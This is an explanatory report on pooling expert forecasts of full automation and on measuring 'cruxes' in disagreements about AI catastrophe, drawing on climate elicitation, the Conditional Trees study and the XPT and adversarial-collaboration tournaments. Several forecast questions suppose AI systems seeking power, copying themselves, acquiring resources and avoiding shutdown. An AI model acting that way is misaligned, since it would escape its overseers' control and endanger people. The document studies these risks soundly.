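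The official curves also show roughly what averaging the two questions would give. By 2048 they stand at a little over 50% for HLMI and just under 20% for FAOL, which gives a mean of about 35%, compared with a median of 20%. By 2103 the mean is lower than the median, at about 64% compared with 80%. The median therefore makes the field look more certain that full automation will come neither very soon nor very late, even though no respondent has become more certain.

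Adamczewski thinks choosing the median has a large effect on the numbers, but he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low." His main reason for choosing it is that the vertical and horizontal versions agree. He is much more confident about showing the range of opinion around the pooled curve. The middle half of experts put the chance of full automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

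Those ranges matter more than the choice between 20% and 35%. A quarter of the answers put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, which a government could safely ignore, and another quarter put it at 60% or more, in which case the government should be preparing now. A government that hears only "20% by 2048" might reasonably treat full automation as a modest long-term risk, without learning how much the answers differ. Some of the gap between the answers comes from the survey's different wordings.

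For readers who insist on something short, he suggests saying only that experts consider full automation "most likely" to become possible between 2048 and 2103. This is better than giving a single year, but it again hides the disagreement among experts. The period also covers only 60% of the pooled probability, which few readers would guess from "most likely."

### The argument from climate science

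Some researchers who interview experts professionally think it is usually better not to pool forecasts. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 climate scientists. Among other things, they asked for a probability distribution for *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Interviews like these are much more searching than a web survey. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, explains that the interviewer first asks for the highest and lowest plausible values, then asks whether anything could produce a more extreme one. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, so that the expert doesn't settle on a number and then adjust too little. A junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature often sits in and points out studies that seem to contradict an answer. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the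 study, but more often the expert knows it well and distrusts it, for example because of how the research group calibrated its instrument. So two experts can have read the same papers and still disagree about what the evidence is.

CCSP's guide reprints the results, and 15 of the 16 distributions for climate sensitivity look broadly similar. The other expert was confident that the warming would be very small, with a central estimate well under 1°C. The same scientists disagreed much more about how warming would change the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, and some disagreed about whether it would grow or shrink. The guide mentions that climate sensitivity had been widely discussed, so some of the agreement about it may reflect years of shared discussion rather than 15 independent judgments.

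Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) argues against combining judgments that rest on different models, as does CCSP's guide. A pollster samples people to learn about a population, but a researcher who interviews climate experts wants to learn about the climate, and the number of experts who hold a view is a poor guide to whether it is true. One expert may have the physics right when all the others are wrong. If 15 experts use one model and one uses another, weighting the experts equally gives the second model a weight of one-sixteenth. That weight depends as much on whom the researchers invited as on the evidence.

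Morgan adds that when experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. He also warns against feeding a pooled distribution into a non-linear model. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming, and two experts expect 1°C and 5°C. The damage is 1 unit on the first view and 25 on the second, which averages to 13. Someone who first averages the warming to 3°C gets only 9. Averaging the probability distributions instead of the estimates avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help when the model needs several inputs, because pooling each input separately mixes one expert's warming estimate with another expert's view of the damage.

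A group that has to agree on a range may understate its members' uncertainty. CCSP compares the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with separate interviews of 24 specialists on how airborne particles affect the climate. Thirteen of the 24 gave ranges that extended below the IPCC's range, and seven gave ranges that extended above it, even on a generous reading of the IPCC's figures. The IPCC's summary was narrower than what many of the specialists believed, though this doesn't prove that the IPCC was overconfident.

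Later research has counted against the outlier of 1995. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, far above that expert's estimate. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2012) compares 29 newly interviewed scientists with 14 from a 2010 study. Both groups also gave substantially higher estimates than the 16 experts from 1995.

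Pooling would have done little harm here. Suppose the 15 had each given a 95% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 1.5°C, and the outlier had given 0.1%. The mean would be 89%, the geometric mean of odds 91% and the median 95%. Only an answer of exactly 0% would have caused trouble, by making the geometric mean zero. The case therefore doesn't support giving outliers extra weight. It also doesn't refute Keith's argument that we can't tell from a head count, in advance, which outliers to dismiss.

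Millner and colleagues also point out that some experts may not have a definite probability to contribute, which is a problem for any pooling rule. They offered each scientist a choice between two $50 bets. One paid if a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls was red. The other paid if climate sensitivity was above the scientist's own median estimate. A scientist who believed that median should be indifferent between the two. Across bets like this at three points of their distributions, five of the 29 scientists made choices that no set of probabilities could explain. The sample is small, and the evidence that vague knowledge caused these choices is only suggestive. But the problem is probably worse for the date of full automation, since climate sensitivity is one of the most studied quantities in climate science.

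Much of the advice against pooling comes from a small group of researchers. Morgan led the work on CCSP's guide and, with Keith, conducted the 1995 interviews, so these sources shouldn't count as three independent opinions. A fair objection to their position is that decision-makers eventually have to act, and every action implicitly gives some weight to each view. A minister who receives 16 separate distributions may do worse by weighing them personally than by using a simple mean.

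CCSP advises that when experts' distributions overlap, analysts can pool them, and the choice of method won't matter much. When experts fall into schools of thought with little overlap, it advises working out the consequences of each school's view separately before deciding how much weight each deserves. LEAP's forecasts mostly fit the first case, because the typical expert's own range is about as wide as the disagreement between experts. The FAOL forecasts are closer to the second, although the evidence that they come from separate schools is weak.

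The comparison with climate science also has limits. Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity that stays roughly the same while scientists study it, but the date of full automation depends partly on investment, politics and war. Morgan cautions that the more an outcome depends on human behavior, the more we should ask whether anyone has the expertise to predict it. If nobody does, showing the experts' answers separately won't help much more than pooling them.

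### A decision that the median gets wrong

Suppose a port needs cranes in 2026 and will scrap them once machines can run the whole terminal. Half its advisers are sure this will happen in 2031, and the other half are sure it will happen in 2061. The median, taken as usual halfway between the two middle answers, is 2046.

The port can lease cranes for $4 million a year, buy refurbished ones that last 20 years for $50 million, or buy new ones that last 35 years for $70 million. The table gives the total cost of four plans in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

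| Plan | Automation in 2031 | Automation in 2046 | Automation in 2061 | Average for 2031 and 2061 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease for as long as necessary | 20 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| Buy refurbished cranes, and replace them if they wear out | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Buy new cranes | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Lease until 2031, then buy new cranes if automation hasn't arrived | 20 | 90 | 90 | 55 |

If the port plans for the median, it buys refurbished cranes, whereas the early camp would lease cranes and the late camp would buy new ones. If the port thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, it should lease until 2031 and then decide, because by then it will know whether the early camp was wrong.

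The mistake here is planning around a single date. Pooling doesn't require that, since an equal mixture of the two camps' distributions would keep both dates and lead to the right plan. But working through each view separately also shows that the exact weights matter little. If the port gives the early camp less than about a 29% chance of being right, buying new cranes is cheapest, and above that it should start by leasing. Refurbished cranes are never the cheapest choice.

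## What a crux is and how to measure one

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change what one or both sides of a disagreement believe. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't wait until then to see who was right, so they need cruxes that can be answered sooner.

Let $U$ be the outcome in dispute and $C$ an event that may happen before it. Whether $C$ happens is a crux for a forecaster if their probability of $U$ if $C$ happens, $P(U \mid C)$, is far from their probability of $U$ if it doesn't, $P(U \mid \text{not } C)$.

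### Talking points, values and words

Many subjects people argue about aren't cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's data package *adversarial-collab* includes the answers of a forecaster with the alias Eve, who gave AI catastrophe a 3% chance. One question was whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve thought this was 15% likely, but put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not it happened. For Eve, cyberattacks are a *talking point*, a subject that comes up in the debate but wouldn't change the forecast.

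People who agree completely about the facts can still disagree because their values differ. Two people who both give catastrophe a 5% chance may disagree about slowing AI down because one cares more about getting its benefits soon. Different forecasts can also lead to the same policies. One skeptic in the same project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A question that moved this person from 1% to 25% would be a crux for their forecast but not for their view on policy.

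Other disagreements are about words. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader put the chance of human extinction from AI at perhaps a fifth of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. If this reader says 5% and someone else says 25%, the reader might mean extinction and the other person an extremely bad outcome, and they might agree about both. They can check by dropping the disputed word and each giving a probability for both events. If the gap disappears, they don't need to look for a crux.

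### Double crux

The term comes from a conversation technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes how two people who disagree can look for a second statement that they disagree about and that is crucial to both of their views. Suppose one person expects AI to take over most office work by 2035 and another doesn't. They also disagree about whether AI will soon be able to work unsupervised for a month. This second disagreement is a double crux if the first person would drop the prediction about office work on learning that it won't, and the other would accept the prediction on learning that it will.

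To find a shared crux, two people first make their disagreement specific. Each then lists the beliefs their view depends on, and they compare lists. When they find a candidate, each imagines learning that they are wrong about it and checks whether they would change their mind about the original disagreement. If both would, they can treat the crux as the new disagreement and start again.

In *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien names Aumann's agreement theorem as one of the ideas behind the technique. According to the theorem, two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. So if two people know each other's views and still disagree, they started from different assumptions, or at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly or doubts that the other is rational.

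The technique seems best suited to people who share a goal. One disagreement that Dan, a CFAR staff member, considers especially suitable is between two founders deciding what their startup should focus on. One commenter under *Double crux* suspected that the crux itself contributed little, and that the technique helps mainly by giving people something to do other than trying to win. If so, a productive conversation is weak evidence that the two people found their real crux.

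Double crux works most naturally for beliefs that people either hold or reject. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance may have a dozen reasons, each worth a few percentage points, and no single discovery would reverse their view. Comparing how much those reasons matter requires numbers.

### How conditional trees work

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used forecasting to search for cruxes. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that may or may not happen, with a forecast of the final outcome at the end of each branch. In this study, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

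The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would make them much more worried. They chose the best one, gave their probability of extinction if that event happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

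Question writers turned these ideas into 75 questions with checkable answers. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life and society failing to respond adequately. The final question left out society's response and listed several ways this lockout could happen by 2030, such as AI systems in some country keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

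Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and five people who knew the experts' views well also ranked the questions. The team used these responses to choose 11 questions and added two popular ones from a forecasting site. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions, while 11 experts answered three or six each.

For each question, forecasters gave $P(U)$, $P(C)$ and $P(U \mid C)$. The remaining probability follows from these:

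$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}.$$

### Expected information

A useful crux has to be reasonably uncertain as well as important. An alien invasion would change almost everyone's forecasts, but hardly anyone expects to learn much by watching for one. McCaslin and colleagues therefore weight each change of mind by its probability. They measure the size of a change from probability $q$ to probability $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

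$$D(p \parallel q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The *value of information* of a question is the average change:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C) \parallel P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C) \parallel P(U)\big).$$

A question's value can be no greater than the value of learning for certain whether $U$ will happen. Dividing the question's value by this maximum gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about $U$ that they expect the answer to remove. The division matters because a forecaster who is already nearly sure has little uncertainty to remove.

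In this invented example, A and B disagree about catastrophe and consider one possible crux.

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Probability of the crux event | 40% | 10% | |
| Probability of catastrophe if the event happens | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

Learning whether the event happens would remove about 9% of A's uncertainty and 11% of B's. The question's value, before it is divided by the maximum, is about seven times as high for A as for B, but the question is a good crux for both.

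### Expected convergence

A question can be informative to both people without bringing them closer. If the event happens, A and B both become more worried and the gap widens from 19 points to 29.5. If it doesn't, the gap halves to 9.5.

The average gap once the answer is known depends on whose probability of the event we use. It is 17.5 points with A's 40% and 11.5 points with B's 10%. McCaslin and colleagues use a compromise, the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which here gives a probability of 21%. The average gap is then 13.8 points, about 27% smaller than today's.

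Their own measure, the *value of discrimination*, uses divergences instead of points. The disagreement between probabilities $a$ and $b$ is

$$D(a \parallel b) + D(b \parallel a) = (a-b)\left(\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}\right),$$

and the value of discrimination is today's disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer. For A and B, disagreement is 0.61 today, 0.66 if the event happens and 0.29 if it doesn't, so they can expect to lose about 39% of it. A negative value would mean that the answer is likely to drive them apart. Real cruxes are much weaker than this invented one. One of the best near-term cruxes that the Forecasting Research Institute found between concerned and skeptical forecasters would close only about 5% of the gap.

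### Whether it will happen and what would follow

A and B disagree about how likely the event is and about how dangerous the world would be with or without it. To separate the two, suppose A accepts B's 10% for the event but keeps the same conditional forecasts. A's probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 12.5%, which closes 7.5 points of the 19-point gap. If B instead accepts A's 40%, B's probability rises from 1% to 2.5%, which closes only 1.5 points. On average, disagreement about whether the event will happen accounts for 4.5 of the 19 points, and disagreement about what would follow accounts for the other 14.5. The economists who mostly agreed about AI capabilities but not about growth disagreed about what would follow.

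Only the first kind makes the gap likely to shrink once the answer is known. Forecasters shouldn't expect their own probability to rise or fall on average, because their current probability should already include any change they expect. A therefore expects to stay at 20% on average and expects B to rise to 2.5%. B expects to stay at 1% and expects A to fall to 12.5%.

If both gave the event the same probability, neither would expect the other to move on average, and the expected gap would still be 19 points. As measured by the value of discrimination, such a question could never be expected to reduce disagreement, and it could increase it. People who want a future event to narrow their disagreement should look for one to which they assign different probabilities. If they agree on how likely the event is but disagree about its consequences, waiting for it probably won't help much, and they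 would do better to look for further cruxes in their reasoning about those consequences.

### What the ratings showed

The table shows five of the questions McCaslin and colleagues tested. "Change in risk" is the average factor by which forecasters would multiply their probability of extinction if the event happened. An AI is "aligned" if it reliably does what its developers intend.

| Event | Superforecasters' change in risk | Uncertainty removed | Experts' change in risk | Uncertainty removed |
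|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or other parts of life, by 2030 | × 13 | 3.6% | × 1.9 | 1.3% |
| A panel judges that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap, by 2030 | × 1.9 | 1.4% | × 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | × 2.4 | 1.6% | × 1.4 | 3.0% |
| AI investment is high but the signs for safety are poor, by 2070 | × 1.3 | 0.5% | × 4.2 | 10.2% |
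| No AI is both highly capable and aligned, by 2070 | × 0.8 | 0.4% | × 1.5 | 14.7% |

The last event makes the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned, highly capable AI would probably have no highly capable AI at all. Splitting the question in two would show how much the groups really disagree.

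The samples are tiny, and no difference between two questions' averages was statistically significant. The superforecasters' figures in the first row come mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk this person sees therefore comes from scenarios in which this very unlikely event happens, so answering the question would remove 25% of their uncertainty. Without this person, the superforecasters' average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction. That is reasonable, but the question is then a crux for the faction and not for the whole group.

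The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The interview questions for 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as these, and would still be about six times as informative without the outlier's answer on the lockout question. A question about AI-made movies had 1,023 traders, the most of any eligible AI question on Manifold, but its value to the superforecasters rounded to zero. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to what would change a forecaster's mind, though this isn't a failure by the sites, since people there mostly choose questions that interest them.

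### Finding cruxes in people's words

Ratings can only compare questions that somebody has thought of, and interviews are one way to find them. In *Deep Limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, might be unable to do. The interviews produced 40 possible limitations and five open scientific questions that helped explain why the experts disagreed. These questions concerned abstraction, generalization, explanatory models, the emergence of planning, and intervention. Deep learning has advanced so much since then that the list of limitations is now mainly of historical interest. The five questions are closer to cruxes than a list of optimists and pessimists would be, but without probabilities we can't tell which mattered most.

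An *argument map* is a diagram that connects a conclusion to the premises and objections that bear on it. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a very capable AI, the AI seeks power, and people fail to stop it. One person gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the steps before it, so their probability of catastrophe is 20%. Another gives 80%, 10% and 12.5%, for a probability of 1%. The map shows that they agree about the first step and should talk about the other two.

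*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends a similar exercise, in which you put your own probabilities into someone else's model. The model's structure may not fit your views, though. A person who worries mostly about people misusing AI could give the second step a very low probability and appear unconcerned.

Researchers can also *code* written explanations by sorting the reasons people give into categories and counting them. Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of explanations from LEAP's participants to find the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. This method covers far more people than interviews can, and the participants explain a forecast they have just made.

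Coders may disagree, and simple agreement rates can hide this. If two coders each find a mention of regulation in 10% of explanations, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so a 90% agreement rate is only 8 percentage points above chance. Counts also depend on how much people write. In LEAP, 47% of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts', so superforecasters had more room to mention any given reason.

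A bigger problem is that a reason many people give may not be a crux. If optimists and pessimists both mention regulation, regulation may be a talking point, or they may disagree about whether it will work. Coding is therefore best for finding candidate questions, which the same people can then rate by making conditional forecasts.

### Do people know what would change their minds?

All these methods rely on people's own accounts of what matters to them, and those accounts may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt them. For the 2030 questions, the values from superforecasters' one-minute answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with those from their 20-minute answers two months later. For the person who drove the lockout result, the question's value was 1.8% of the maximum based on their original answers and 25% based on their later ones.

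For questions about 2050 and 2070 the correlation was 0.99, probably mostly because one person rated the same question very high in both rounds. Still, five of the eight superforecasters had individual correlations of at least 0.9 on these later questions. Some of the changes on the 2030 questions may also reflect more careful thought, news or revised wording. The low correlation is a good reason to distrust quick ratings, but it doesn't show that slower ones are useless.

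A direct test will be possible when the first questions resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again after 2030 for their forecasts of extinction, and comparing these with what they had said they would believe. Until then, a reported crux is an untested forecast of how a person's own view would change.

Conditional forecasts can also be incoherent. Suppose B had given the event a 30% chance, and catastrophe a 5% chance if the event happened. The chance of both would then be 1.5%, which is more than the 1% B gave for catastrophe overall. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this mistake at first. Their survey flagged incoherent answers for revision, and the team followed up on any that were still incoherent. This guarantees that the numbers are consistent, but forecasters can make them so by changing whichever number is easiest to change.

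By the same rule, if B gives catastrophe a 1% chance, B can't coherently assign more than a 5% chance to ever learning something that would raise that estimate to 20%. A may find it frustrating that B can't name a likely event that would bring B around to A's view, but no coherent person at 1% could name one, so it isn't a sign of stubbornness.

### Cruxes that resolve too late

Some of the most important cruxes won't have answers for decades. The experts expected the answers to questions about 2050 and 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030, a statistically significant difference. The superforecasters' averages were much closer, at 1.5% and 1.2%. So the objection is strong for the experts, who worry about AI systems that may not exist by 2030.

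One way around the delay is to ask what experts will believe at an earlier date. The pathogen question, for example, is whether a panel of experts will think by 2030 that making such a pathogen is likely to become possible within 70 years. The answer comes sooner, but its reliability depends on the panel's judgment.

Another way is to look for early signs of a later crux, though these are usually much less informative. Suppose A and B's crux event can't happen until 2070, but by 2030 a sign will move A's probability of the event from 40% to either 60% or 20%, with equal chances. If the sign affects A's probability of catastrophe only by changing the probability of the event, A's probability of catastrophe moves to 25% or 15%. The sign removes about 1.6% of A's uncertainty, compared with 9% for the event itself.

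Several signs together can be more informative than one. Seven superforecasters forecast the chance of extinction for all 16 combinations of four highly rated events, two with a deadline of 2030 and two with a deadline of 2050. On average, they would consider extinction about 11 times as likely as they do now if all four happened, and about a third as likely if none did. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now lets anyone forecast extinction with and without each of the four events, but the series doesn't close until 2100.

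## What debate and new evidence do to disagreement

When a crux won't resolve for years, people who disagree can still share what they know now. In theory, this should bring honest people closer to agreement. Twice since 2022, researchers have organized long debates between people who think AI could well destroy humanity this century and people who doubt it, but neither debate reduced the disagreement much. Some forecasts have since moved in response to news about AI, but news doesn't always bring people closer to agreement either.

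### What theory predicts

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree. This theorem, which is behind double crux, is the usual reason to expect debate to work. "Knowingly" means that the people's current probabilities are *common knowledge*, so each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Suppose two forecasters both start by giving a catastrophe a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. One sees evidence that triples the odds and moves to 43%. The other sees separate evidence that divides the odds by four and moves to 6%. When they exchange their new estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because both know they started at 20%. Both then multiply the starting odds by 3 and by 1/4, and they agree on odds of 3 to 16, or about 16%, without having described their evidence.

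The result depends heavily on both forecasters starting at the same probability. If the second had started at 0.1%, the same combined evidence would leave them at about 16% and 0.075%. Sharing evidence multiplies both forecasters' odds by the same amount, so their odds would remain 250 times apart.

People may also fail to agree because they read the same evidence differently or doubt that the other side is reasoning well. Some evidence is hard to pass on, such as an engineer's sense of how AI systems fail. People may also defend a view because their friends or employers hold it, or they may run out of time.

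### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organizers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally let each mixed team see another team's arguments.

Participants had incentives to write persuasive arguments. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 any time soon, so the organizers also rewarded meta-predictions, which are forecasts of what other participants would say. That gave people a reason to learn how the other group thought, even if they believed that group was wrong.

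AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or disease. The groups often agreed about near-term AI progress.

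Critics suggested several reasons why the groups didn't converge. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a few months while discussing a dozen other questions. Another commentator noticed that team discussion faded as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted to being unprepared to defend the more worried view, having mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype.

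All these criticisms imply that a better debate would have worked. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

### Eight weeks of organized argument

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

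The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be unusually important, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when online discussions turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

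The forecasts were about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. The skeptics contributed almost nothing to this change, and their mean fell. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' before the debate and 208 times afterward, a reduction of only about 8% on a logarithmic scale.

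Even this small change probably overstates the effect of the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. A comparison group that followed the news but didn't debate would have shown how much of the change the debate caused.

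Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to agreement. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics think killing everyone would be very hard and find the case for danger too theoretical. Skeptics knew that their opponents think AI progress is fast and alignment is unsolved. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people can list an argument without appreciating its force, but these participants had clearly heard each other's case.

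The way participants were selected limits how far the result applies to debate in general. The skeptics had already spent months in the XPT, a tournament designed to change their minds, and the institute chose them because they ended it with forecasts below 1%. People who had moved toward the experts during the tournament were ineligible. Someone who has never thought about AI risk might respond quite differently.

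### The strongest crux

If the two sides disagreed only about what AI will be able to do by 2030, the answer to a single question could settle their disagreement. In an invented example from the report, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but they agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

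The participants found nothing like this. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, and spent about an hour on each of four. The best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the wild.

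This question, in its short or long version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs. The median concerned participant gave the event a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

For the typical pair, Blake and Yael (the names are aliases), it would still do little.

| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
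|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove 5.35% of this pair's disagreement on average, which they convert to 1.2 percentage points. The 5.35% comes from their divergence measure, which doesn't convert directly to percentage points. Weighting the two gaps in the last column by the pair's combined probability for the event gives a reduction of about 1.0 percentage point.

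Using Blake's 15% for the event instead of the combined figure would shrink the gap by 1.8 points on average, while using Yael's 31.5% wouldn't shrink it at all.

Blake and Yael will disagree more than before if METR finds these abilities. They will converge only if METR doesn't find them, because Yael will then worry less. The median skeptic would react much more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thinks such a finding is very unlikely.

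Answering the same question would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, mostly because Riley gives the event a 55% chance and Flint only 1%. Several surprises together could narrow the gap more than any one of them, but participants didn't forecast combinations of events.

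Some evidence would move people's views in opposite directions. Participants forecast the probability that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. But when asked what such growth would mean, ten participants said that catastrophe would be more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Each group contained both opinions, so such growth wouldn't settle the argument.

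### More agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never."

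The skeptics expected such a long delay because they thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

Participants also gave probabilities for bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a large fall in people's reported well-being.

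| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group's forecasts imply a 40% chance of something bad, and the skeptics' imply 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the skeptics' figure a surprising result of the project. That figure shows that the skeptics weren't complacent, and one of them said that a 1% risk counts as high.

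Still, some of the agreement comes from combining very different outcomes, so two people can give similar totals while worrying about different things. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. For a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, the skeptics' median was higher, at 4% compared with 2%. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000, so the agreement is better evidence about participants' attitudes than about the risk.

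When the question changed from existential catastrophe to AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, the groups' medians were still 32% and 1%. They therefore disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

### Differences in outlook

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but part of their disagreement was about which claim was extraordinary, rather than about AI itself. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would go on safely sharing a planet with something much more intelligent than they are, when so many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

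The concerned participant Teshi described the same difference as "default success" versus "default failure." A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 3%. A concerned participant lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five of those at the same odds, the risk is about 97%. Both calculations are valid, but they start from different assumptions about which outcome happens unless something prevents it. More evidence about any single step would not change that starting assumption.

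The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Many of the concerned were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics distrusted them and wanted evidence of real AI systems behaving dangerously. For example, the median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance that researchers would find a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

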